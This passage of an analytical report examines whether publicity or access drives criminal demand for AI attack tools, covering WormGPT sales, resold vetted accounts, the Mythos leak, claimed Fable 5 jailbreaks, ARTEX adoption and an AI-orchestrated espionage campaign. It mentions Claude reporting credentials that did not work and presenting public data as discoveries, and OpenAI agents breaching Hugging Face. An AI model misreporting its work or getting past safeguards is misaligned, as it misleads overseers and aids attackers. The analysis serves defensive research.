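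0.241 × $26,783 + 2.41 × $1,542 ≈ $10,200

The average payment would then be about $120, close to the €109 monthly price that Lin and colleagues list for WormGPT. The published total implies an average of $337.

Either total is small for a product that newspapers around the world had described as a serious threat. Neither total shows how much of the revenue came from the coverage. An anonymous reader commented under Krebs's article that the programmer would have given up long before if alarming stories hadn't increased his sales. The payment record can't be used to test this claim because it starts about a week after SlashNext published its report, so it includes no sales from before the coverage.

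It also contains payments made about a month after the closure, and some of the money may have gone to impostors. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT on a website that promised automatic access but never received it, and other forum users reported the same experience. Such a payment is evidence of demand but not of uptake, because the buyer gave up money and got nothing to use.

### Copies, rivals and fake sellers

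Other sellers quickly made use of WormGPT's fame. Lin and colleagues searched nine criminal markets and forums and found that advertisements for criminal chatbots rose from 2 to 12 during July and August 2023. Advertisements for Evil-GPT and WolfGPT called them alternatives to WormGPT, and the seller of EscapeGPT claimed to offer better performance at a much lower price.

The sellers evidently expected the name to attract customers. But they needed very few, because such a chatbot is cheap to set up. Several services relied on OpenAI's models or on models that anyone could download. Even WormGPT was much like other uncensored models apart from its large dataset, its programmer told Krebs.

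Many of these products were unreliable. Lin and colleagues identified 14 services and obtained nine, two of them as free samples. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked what it could do, and refused to sell. By March 2024, only four of the nine still worked. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the models they depended on.

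Chatbots that anyone could open without dealing with a criminal seller attracted far more use. On FlowGPT, a public site for sharing AI applications, the researchers found 73 that produced usable malicious content. These averaged 10,603 recorded uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary applications. Trying one takes little effort, so many visitors were probably just curious. The heavy use still suggests that convenience matters a great deal, because these applications had none of WormGPT's fame.

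The researchers also looked for traces of actual attacks by comparing phishing material from the criminal services with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages. They found no match. This is only weak evidence against uptake, since a chatbot can write a different email each time and 71 emails is a small sample.

Sellers still use the WormGPT name, although the original product is gone. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review by a security company, describes a copycat version on sale in 2026 for $15 or $50 a month, less than half the price of the original. The coverage in 2023 evidently created a brand that later sellers could use for free, but they have not been able to charge much for products sold under it.

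### Resold accounts and vetted access

Much of the 2026 market consists of access to models that ordinary customers also use. ReliaQuest found sellers offering discounted premium accounts, API keys (codes that let a program use a company's AI model and bill an account for it) and subscriptions to criminal chatbots. Building a dependable attack tool is expensive and difficult, so most criminals try to get more out of products that already exist.

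Accounts for vetted defenders have become especially attractive to criminals. AI models' refusals to help with hacking also obstruct network defenders, so OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give verified security teams more freedom for legitimate work. A criminal with such an account can expect fewer refusals and a lower risk of a ban.

ReliaQuest describes a thread in which a forum member called these programmes the only stable option. He named accounts for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. He preferred them to the more capable Claude Fable 5, explaining that "even the smartest model is useless for our purposes" if its restrictions hold. Several members asked how to get such an account, and one said he had already paid $500. A seller then advertised accounts at $140 and gradually raised the price to $600, citing "high demand".

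The price rise is weak evidence of demand. ReliaQuest couldn't verify the seller's claims, so he may not have had any accounts, sold any, or received $600 for one. Sellers can invent high demand to hurry buyers. Even if the accounts were real, the price could have risen because AI companies were reducing the supply by closing them. The $500 purchase is also unconfirmed, and an accomplice of the seller could have made it up. The questions from several members are better evidence, but they only show that people were interested.

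The same seller offered API keys for 80% less than the official price. Anyone who had paid full price would lose money selling them for that, so the keys, if they existed, were probably stolen or obtained through fraud. They would work only until the AI company cancelled them, and a cheap key that stops working after a day may cost more per completed task than an expensive one that lasts.

Publicity may have contributed to this trade even without dramatic demonstrations, because AI companies have to tell legitimate security teams that vetted access exists, and criminals can read the same information. But the thread became popular after a forum member recommended the accounts as stable, and buyers could have learned about them from him alone.

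### What keeps buyers paying

Publicity probably influences buyers most when they can't judge quality in advance. d'Antoine observes that even professional customers generally can't inspect an exploit before they pay. RuMarket reduced this problem by vetting its members and punishing cheats. Most sellers also used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods. Reputation mattered there too, since about half of the standalone exploits came from sellers who had been members for at least six months.

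Most chatbot sellers had no such record. Lin and colleagues found that most of the sellers' accounts dated from after February 2023 and seemed to exist mainly to promote chatbots. A newcomer who had read about WormGPT could recognize it by little except its name, which an impostor could copy. The original WormGPT seller was an exception. His HackForums account dated from January 2021, so some of his sales may have come from his standing on the forum rather than from press coverage.

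Buyers learn about quality once they start using a product, and this limits how much a seller can earn from fame alone. Suppose that press coverage brings one chatbot 100 customers, and that 10% of its subscribers renew each month. The expected number of monthly payments is

100 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1² + …) = 100 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 111

If a reliable but little-known service had only 30 customers and 90% renewed each month, it would receive 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 payments in total. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why counting first purchases can exaggerate the lasting demand that publicity creates.

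The criminals in ReliaQuest's review seem to choose in roughly this way. They increasingly prefer open-weight models without safety restrictions, although the best commercial models are more capable. They prefer them because the models behave predictably, no company can shut them off, and running them on their own computers protects their privacy. ReliaQuest selected the posts it discusses and gives no counts, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But publicity is unlikely to be the main cause, because the press covers the most capable commercial models more than the open-weight models these criminals prefer.

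Experienced buyers therefore appear to care more about reliability, price and ease of use than about publicity, and the RuMarket price data support this. Publicity more clearly affects which names newcomers recognize and sellers put on their products. Some advertisements now borrow the name of Anthropic's Mythos, for example. Advertisements like these are good evidence that sellers expect a famous model's name to attract customers, but they don't show that anyone has paid.

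## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced while access was withheld

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, criminals could read about the model but not buy it. The news about Heartbleed and ChatGPT, by contrast, came with something attackers could use. Attackers had almost the same tools the day after the Mythos announcement as the day before, so any sudden change in their behaviour was probably a reaction to the news. The case is therefore close to a test of publicity alone. These conditions lasted about nine weeks, until Anthropic released a public version on June 9.

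### What Anthropic published and what it held back

The launch statement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

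In a technical post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the model a watershed moment for security. In one experiment, they asked AI models to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, using a test version that lacked some of the browser's protections. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The researchers also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. That anecdote may interest criminals more than any score, because it suggests they could get working exploits without knowing how to write them.

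More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the post leaves out the details. For some flaws it includes a hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. The researchers point out that until then the hash proves nothing about the document's contents, and the document could be empty. On April 7, outsiders therefore had to take most of the claims on trust.

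The announcement still contained some information that attackers could use. The post explains how the model took over servers running the FreeBSD operating system through a flaw that had recently become public. It also describes two exploits for Linux flaws, which Carlini and colleagues considered safe to publish because patches had been available for over a year. For these flaws the announcement was an ordinary technical disclosure, and a study of publicity would have to leave them out.

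The advice to defenders matters more. The post says that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the researchers looked, although it was much worse at exploiting them. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because attackers who couldn't get Mythos learned that a model already on sale could do part of the same work.

### Critics of the announcement

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, so Altman was hardly a neutral critic. *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse* relays a more measured view that Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm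 Semgrep, gave to Reuters. He called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the public response went beyond what anyone knew.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had to speak publicly because the security industry needed to prepare. He expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months.

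Independent tests support part of Anthropic's claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model outperformed earlier models at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and puts the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

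The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Anthropic's partners found many more flaws than before, but they had up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners.

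Anthropic's two claims could influence criminals in different ways. If older models were already good at finding flaws, an attacker persuaded by the news could start searching with them at once. The larger advance was in writing exploits, but because Anthropic withheld access to the new model, the news could only make attackers want that capability.

### Sceptics and speculators on the forums

The announcement started discussions among established members of criminal forums. Sophos found that some doubted Anthropic's claim, while many speculated about what AI could do for them. Sophos gives no counts, and its examples are too few to show which view was more common. It doesn't describe anyone offering money for access to Mythos.

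The same review describes several AI products that criminals promoted that spring. On April 9, two days after the Mythos announcement, a seller advertised a new version of an intrusion tool that connects to Claude, and on April 12 another introduced an AI tool for card fraud and malware. These may not have been responses to Mythos, because a marketplace for stolen data had advertised its machine-learning features on March 25 and a forum member had recommended a free AI hacking assistant on April 5. Developers also need time to build a product, so the April 9 advertisement probably reflects earlier plans, although the seller may have added the mention of Claude because of the news.

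### The Discord group

One group apparently gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly. The report relied on one anonymous source, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems and had no sign that its own systems were affected.

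SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that one member of the group that gained access worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another AI company to locate the model. The members belonged to a Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased AI models. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* reports that Bloomberg's source said they were interested in "playing around" with such models and had not used Mythos for cybersecurity.

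Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing message was "effectively a challenge", like a hacking contest won by getting access. The timing gives this some support, because the group reportedly got in only on the day of the announcement, although Anthropic says many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. But Anthropic also gave more organizations access that day, which may have created the opening. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, and that a leak was bound to happen.

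The group's history suggests that the danger was not the main attraction. The same source said that the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, so its members evidently wanted new models whether or not Anthropic had called them dangerous. They also reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection, so their harmless use could reflect caution as well as a lack of interest in hacking. The case shows demand for access, but nobody has reported a resulting attack.

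### No second jump in April

NordLayer's monthly count of AI posts shows no large reaction to the announcement. The count rose by about 1,100 in February, to roughly 2,500, and stayed near that level through May.

A smaller reaction could be hidden in the monthly totals. If the announcement had raised discussion by 11%, NordLayer's average for a new release, and the effect had lasted two weeks, it would have added

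2,500 × 0.11 × 14/30 ≈ 128 posts

or about 5% of the monthly total, which is too little to notice in a series that is only roughly level. The count may also have missed people who wrote only "Mythos" without naming Claude.

A second source also places the increase before the announcement. The security company Halcyon searched Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five criminal markets for posts about AI tools. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that Halcyon found 38 such posts in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. Anyone who compared December with May could easily mistake growth that had already happened by February for an effect of the Mythos announcement.

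The lasting rise in discussion in February came with a better model that forum members could use. Discussion hardly changed in April, when they heard about a much stronger model that they couldn't use. This suggests that access matters more than news, but with only one case of each kind, other differences between the two months could explain the different responses.

### The June releases

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the partners who already had the Preview. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but separate AI filters, called classifiers, detected cybersecurity requests and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. In principle, the public got the model without the cyber capabilities that had made it famous. Bloomberg reported the release under the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic still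 expected adversaries to try to get around the classifiers, because they could profit from the capabilities being blocked.

ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking member of the forum ReHub who announced on June 10 that Fable 5 had come out the day before. This person claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and used weaknesses in it to bypass the security restrictions. The post included a demonstration and a complete jailbreak file. Someone on the forum Exploit asked whether anyone had tried the jailbreak.

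The claim may be overstated, because the classifiers are separate from the model and a trick that exploits the system prompt wouldn't necessarily get past them. A hacker outside these forums also announced a jailbreak soon after the launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was genuine.

Forum members debated in April whether Mythos was as good as Anthropic said, and in June some tried to jailbreak its public version. But the two accounts come from different companies, and ZeroFox was looking specifically for jailbreaks. Nobody could have jailbroken Mythos in April without access to it, so the lack of attempts then doesn't mean that nobody wanted to.

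The interest extended beyond the famous model. On June 8, the day before the release, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major AI models, including Opus 4.8. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by June 16. Criminals evidently try to jailbreak most capable models, and two forum posts aren't enough to show that two months of publicity made them try harder with the publicized one.

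Access ended after three days. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut both off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

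Bostrom's reasoning about clumsy suppression implies that the order could have convinced criminals that Fable 5 was more valuable than it was. The order also created a second period in which people could read about the model but not use it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Access for ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview announced | None |
| June 9 | Fable 5 released | Yes, with cybersecurity requests passed to Opus 4.8 |
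| June 12 | Fable 5 suspended | None |
| July 1 | Fable 5 restored | Yes, with a stricter filter |

Daily counts of forum members asking for access or offering to pay for it would help separate the effect of news from the effect of access. If news creates demand, these requests should rise after April 7 and again after June 12. If people mostly respond to what they can use, the larger increases should follow June 9 and July 1. The researchers would also need to track requests for other models, in case the forums were busier overall on those dates. NordLayer's series can't be used for this because it is monthly and ends in May.

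### Products that claim to be Mythos

In October, Flashpoint found an advertisement on the criminal forum Exploit for an AI attack agent called Nexus Code. Flashpoint did not verify the seller's claims that the agent was built on Mythos 5.1, could develop exploits and phishing pages, and had already been used against real targets.

Since October 6, Anthropic has let qualified security professionals apply for access to Mythos 5.1. A seller with a resold or fraudulent account could have had the real model, but it would have been far easier to put the Mythos name on a cheaper model, as sellers did with WormGPT. Criminals also use well-known AI names as bait. The same monthly review mentions fake desktop versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus that installed malware.

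The advertisement appeared six months after the first announcement, by which time newer versions had been in the news several times, so it can't be traced to the publicity in April.

### What remains mixed together

The date the publicity began is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that a security lapse had exposed details of the model in a public database before April 7, and that Fortune reported its existence. The leaked text described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, according to WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Cybersecurity Capabilities*, but gave no benchmark numbers. If some criminals reacted to the leak, comparing the weeks just before and after April 7 would understate the effect of the news.

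The announcement may also have led some attackers to wait. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to make models of this class widely available, and Graham estimated that rivals would catch up in six to 18 months. Criminals who believed them had less reason to spend money on exploits that spring. Their demand would then have appeared only after June, when it would have looked like a response to access.

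Rival models are the hardest factor to remove. By early June people could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI found to be close to an early version of Mythos Preview in cyber ability, though well behind the version that partners received. Attackers could have turned to it whether or not the April headlines had inspired them. If the usual lag of about eight months holds, a downloadable equivalent should also appear around December 2026. Changes in attacks during the first few weeks after April 7 are therefore much better evidence of publicity's effect than changes over the rest of the year.

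## AI-assisted attacks: what tool releases and threat-intelligence reports show

News about Mythos came out two months before the public could use any version of it. When someone publishes an AI attack tool, people can download it as soon as they hear about it, as with exploit code. Such a tool is the closest AI counterpart to a proof-of-concept exploit, but it is more general because its operator can aim it at almost any target rather than a single flaw.

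Most of these tools began as software for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack an organization's systems with its permission. The software connects an AI model to ordinary hacking programs, and the model selects the next step. Security companies call this kind of software an agentic offensive framework. Operators can usually choose the model, so an old framework may become more capable when they connect a better model.

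### Forum interest in HexStrike-AI

The security company Check Point (2025) reported that people on criminal forums were discussing the HexStrike-AI framework within hours of its release. It said the framework could direct more than 150 specialized AI agents and that attackers were trying to use it against recent zero-days. Some claimed it let them exploit the flaws faster.

Other accounts make stronger claims on the same basis. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that a Check Point director posted screenshots in which "alleged threat actors" discussed the framework. An entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), describes the result as "real-world security breaches". The entry is labeled as AI-generated.

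Screenshots of forum posts are evidence of interest in HexStrike-AI and perhaps of attempts to use it. To confirm that it was used in an intrusion, investigators would need traces of it in the victim's or attacker's records. A hacked Citrix system wouldn't be enough, because attackers can exploit a zero-day without AI. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) later provided stronger support by listing HexStrike among the frameworks seen in real attacks by November 2026, more than a year after the forum posts.

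The quick reaction suggests that criminals watch for new tools. But they were reacting to something they could download for free, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would have responded to the news alone.

### ARTEX in real intrusions

The evidence is much better for ARTEX, a framework that a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes how the operator enters a target and a goal, one AI agent divides the work into tasks, and other agents carry them out with little further input. The developer designed it for authorized testing, but within weeks, published reports had documented its use by criminals and in targeted intrusions.

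McCarthy and Ramati of Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, describe a campaign they linked, "at varying confidence", to more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November. In one successful intrusion, the attacker used stolen credentials to reach private code, then collected and copied more passwords and keys. The software had labelled many of its requests and files as test work, which helped the investigators connect incidents at different victims. In another case, an operator's logs leaked, so Wiz could see both sides of the attack. The logs are very strong evidence because they don't depend on an attacker's boasts or on a guess from the speed of the attack.

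Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that Microsoft researchers also found attackers using ARTEX to search stored code for passwords and keys. McCarthy and Ramati caution that many unrelated operators use ARTEX, so the incidents are not one campaign.

Attackers have adopted other public frameworks too. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook discontinued its free testing tool because attackers were using it. Independent copies are still available.

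### Counting ARTEX installations

ARTEX's developer withdrew the framework from GitHub on October 8. The security company Intezer found 8,427 publicly reachable ARTEX consoles, the web pages operators use to control the framework, between June 1 and November 24, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after October 8.

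The growth in these figures started before the withdrawal, so they are only weak evidence that the withdrawal itself made people want ARTEX, the effect that Bostrom's point about clumsy suppression would predict. Intezer found 831 consoles before the withdrawal. Fewer than 50 of these can have appeared in August, and presumably few in July, which leaves nearly 800 for the five weeks or so before October 8. That is about 150 a week, at least 15 times the August rate. An English translation also appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal, which made the tool accessible to more people.

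Researchers and authorized testers, not attackers, run many of the consoles. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moves to a new server counts twice. The median console was reachable for eight days, and an operator who changed address every eight days from October 8 onward would account for about six of the 7,596 new consoles. The count also misses operators who hide their consoles.

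TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that earlier scans found more than 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth of them (140 or more) alongside other malicious tools, though authorized testers may use some of the same tools. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) covers findings from Censys, an internet-scanning company. The article's headline makes a stronger claim than its summary, which states only that use "could be spreading" far beyond the campaigns reported so far.

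Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the framework, 1,608 of them live. The company also looked inside some attackers' consoles and found that the attackers could set a goal and leave the AI agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. Those consoles are evidence of uptake. The other systems don't show that anyone attacked a target, but they are better evidence of demand than forum posts, because installing a framework takes some effort.

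### How investigators recognize AI in an attack

No single organization can usually observe an AI-assisted attack from beginning to end.

| Observer | What it can observe | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests and answers on its own service | Use of downloaded models or rival services, and what happened to the victim |
| Security firm investigating an intrusion | The victim's logs and any files the attacker left | The attacker's requests to a model, and work done before the intrusion |
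| Company that scans the internet | Servers that run a recognizable tool | Hidden servers, and what operators do with the tool |
| Government agency | Victims' reports, intelligence and other organizations' findings | Attacks that nobody reports or recognizes as AI-assisted |

An AI company has the most direct evidence that someone used its model. Its software flags suspicious conversations, and investigators read them and look for related accounts. They may see a user ask for malware but not learn whether that person used it.

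A security firm knows that an attack happened but has to infer that AI took part. Some malware makes this easy. In November 2025, Google described a program that Russian state hackers used in Ukraine, which requested commands from a public AI model while it ran. The program contained these requests, so there was little doubt about AI's role. Frameworks such as ARTEX leave recognizable labels, and the timing of their actions can also be a clue. The Hacker News mentions sign-in attempts exactly one second apart. Timing is weaker evidence than a label because an ordinary script can also act at regular intervals.

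Code style is even weaker evidence of AI use. In *AI vs. AI* (2025), Microsoft concluded that criminals had probably used an AI model to disguise the code in a phishing campaign, based on signs such as needlessly complex code and wordy names. But human programmers can write code like this too, and an attacker who asks a model for concise code would leave fewer of these signs.

### From help with tasks to whole attacks

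The AI companies' reports from 2025 mostly describe criminals who used AI to do familiar work faster. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models found attackers adding AI to old methods and did not find that the models gave them new offensive abilities. Some criminals had already used AI more extensively. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them.

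Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes the results. The users of these accounts sought help with every stage of an attack, and 67.3% used AI to develop offensive tools such as malware.

That percentage describes the accounts Anthropic caught, which may differ from those it missed. Suppose 500 malicious accounts write malware and another 500 only research targets. If Anthropic catches 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, it bans 400 malware writers and 200 target researchers. Two-thirds of the banned accounts would have written malware, compared with half of all malicious accounts. These numbers are invented, but malware requests are plausibly easier to recognize than questions about a company's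 staff or software.

Google found in September 2026 that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from simple requests to AI agents (*ARTEX and Friends*, 2026). By the end of October it was publishing guidance on highly automated intrusions, and in November it published a post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

Mancini's *Google* (2026), an article in The Hill, explains that the level of autonomy Google said attackers had reached still involves at least one human operator, while the AI carries out several stages of the attack. Google also reported systems that examine software updates, work out which flaw a patch fixes and build an attack without human involvement. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers were mostly exploiting unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, without groundbreaking methods.

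Some AI attacks are not evidence of attacker demand. Mancini discusses the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. No criminal had asked for it, so a study of what criminals want should exclude it, though it still counts as an AI-caused incident.

### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known company report of this kind. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Claude Code, pretended to be doing authorized security tests, and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. It targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few.

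Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Critics objected mainly that outsiders could verify little of Anthropic's report. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search their own records for the same attacker. Without them, readers had to rely on Anthropic for the campaign's size and the attackers' identity.

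The estimate of 80% to 90% is also hard to interpret. If an AI agent performs 95 routine steps and a person makes 5 decisions, the AI has done 95% of the work by number of steps, but the person's share could be much larger than 5% if steps are weighted by their value, especially if one of the decisions was which organization to attack. Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

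Others questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have an interest in how readers interpreted the case, and its report also promoted the use of Claude for defence. But the company had the attackers' conversations with Claude, so its report is good evidence that they used the model, though weaker evidence of how independently the model worked.

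The attack came before the report, and the group used a product that Anthropic openly sold, so the attack is not evidence that publicity created the demand. The report could have inspired later attackers, but showing this would require evidence of where they got the idea.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a wave of AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed this rise since September and that organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The agency identified ARTEX as the framework receiving the most attention and named five others. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but worked faster, searched more thoroughly and paid little to operate at scale.

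Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements may concern different things. Attackers using ARTEX often rely on stolen passwords and exposed keys, so their attacks could increase without a rise in the exploitation of newly found flaws. This would also fit the vulnerability records that Lbath and colleagues studied, in which attackers had not become noticeably faster. Alternatively, the agency may have recognized some of the September and October attacks only in November.

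Reports from other countries also point to a rise. Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, places the start of the wave in Asia in September. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day.

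Better recognition of AI use could raise counts of AI-assisted attacks, but it can't explain the increase in the Japanese figure, because a company can report a breach without knowing whether the attacker used AI. Many of the cases are thought to involve AI, but the figure doesn't show how many. Reports can also outnumber attacks, because one breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report.

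YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) describes a November FBI alert that copies and a paid edition of ARTEX remained in use. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in, so would-be attackers risked becoming victims, as they do with some fake PoCs. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) covers the FBI's broader December 5 warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

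McCarthy and Ramati report faster growth than any of the agencies. Wiz had linked nine publicly disclosed incidents to AI agents by the end of October, and in about three weeks companies disclosed another 20. Companies often announce breaches well after they happen, so some of the 20 may have started earlier. Requests for Wiz's help with intrusions also tripled. Like the Japanese figure, this increase doesn't depend on anyone recognizing that AI was involved, but worried companies may call for help sooner when attacks are in the news.

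### What could explain the rise

The NCSC attributes the lower cost and greater scale of attacks largely to widely available attack frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin doesn't mention publicity as a cause when describing the NCSC's reasoning. Cisco Talos similarly concludes that ARTEX's free release and the continued availability of copies "almost certainly facilitated adoption". None of the sources on the autumn rise offers evidence that publicity contributed to it.

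The evidence that better models explain the rise in autumn 2026 is partly indirect. The NCSC followed its November post with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in leading models changes the risk for every organization. The history of HexStrike-AI is consistent with that explanation. It was free and attracted criminals' interest in September 2025, but the reports described here show no comparable rise afterward. Publicity and a free framework were apparently not enough to cause one at that time. Better models may explain the difference, but ARTEX may also have been easier to use, and investigators may have missed more of the earlier attacks.

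Cheap open-weight models and resold accounts can lower the cost of an attack. A framework that tries thousands of approaches sends many requests to a model, and paying full price for them could make a speculative attack unprofitable. Investigators could measure how much this matters by recording which model each intruder used and how they paid for it. If most had used ordinary accounts with the leading AI companies, cheap open models and resellers would explain little of the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

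Closer monitoring probably explains some of the recorded increase. During the autumn, Wiz and other companies published the traces these frameworks typically leave, which let defenders find attacks they would previously have recorded as ordinary intrusions. Investigators could correct for this by searching stored logs from before September for the same traces. But monitoring can't readily explain the whole rise, because reported breaches in Japan and requests for Wiz's help also increased.

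Publicity is the hardest explanation to assess because it grew along with ARTEX. The framework has far more exposed consoles than its competitors and gets the most press. Headlines may have attracted users, or reporters may have covered ARTEX because it already had so many. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, interviewed several people distributing the withdrawn tool. Readers could learn from the article that copies were still easy to find, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. But three days before the article appeared, GitHub users were making a new copy of the tool's English version about every two minutes.

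The effect of publicity may also depend on the other causes. Suppose 10,000 criminals know about a framework and 1% of them can use it successfully, giving 100 users. If publicity doubles the audience and better models raise the share who can use it to 5%, the number of users rises to 1,000. Publicity alone would have added 100 users, and better models alone 400. The other 400 appear only because both changed, so there is no single correct share of the increase to assign to publicity. In this example, the same publicity also adds more users when more of the audience can use the tool.

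Existing records could provide a more direct test. GitHub shows a project's owner which websites recent visitors came from, so the people distributing copies of ARTEX could see how many arrived from news articles. That would show an effect on downloads but wouldn't separate criminals from researchers. Leaked operator logs and seized messages could connect news coverage to attacks if they included both a link to an article and a later attack. If the press covered only one of several equally available frameworks, a difference-in-differences comparison of their daily installations would be stronger still.

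### Incentives, hidden data and missing traces

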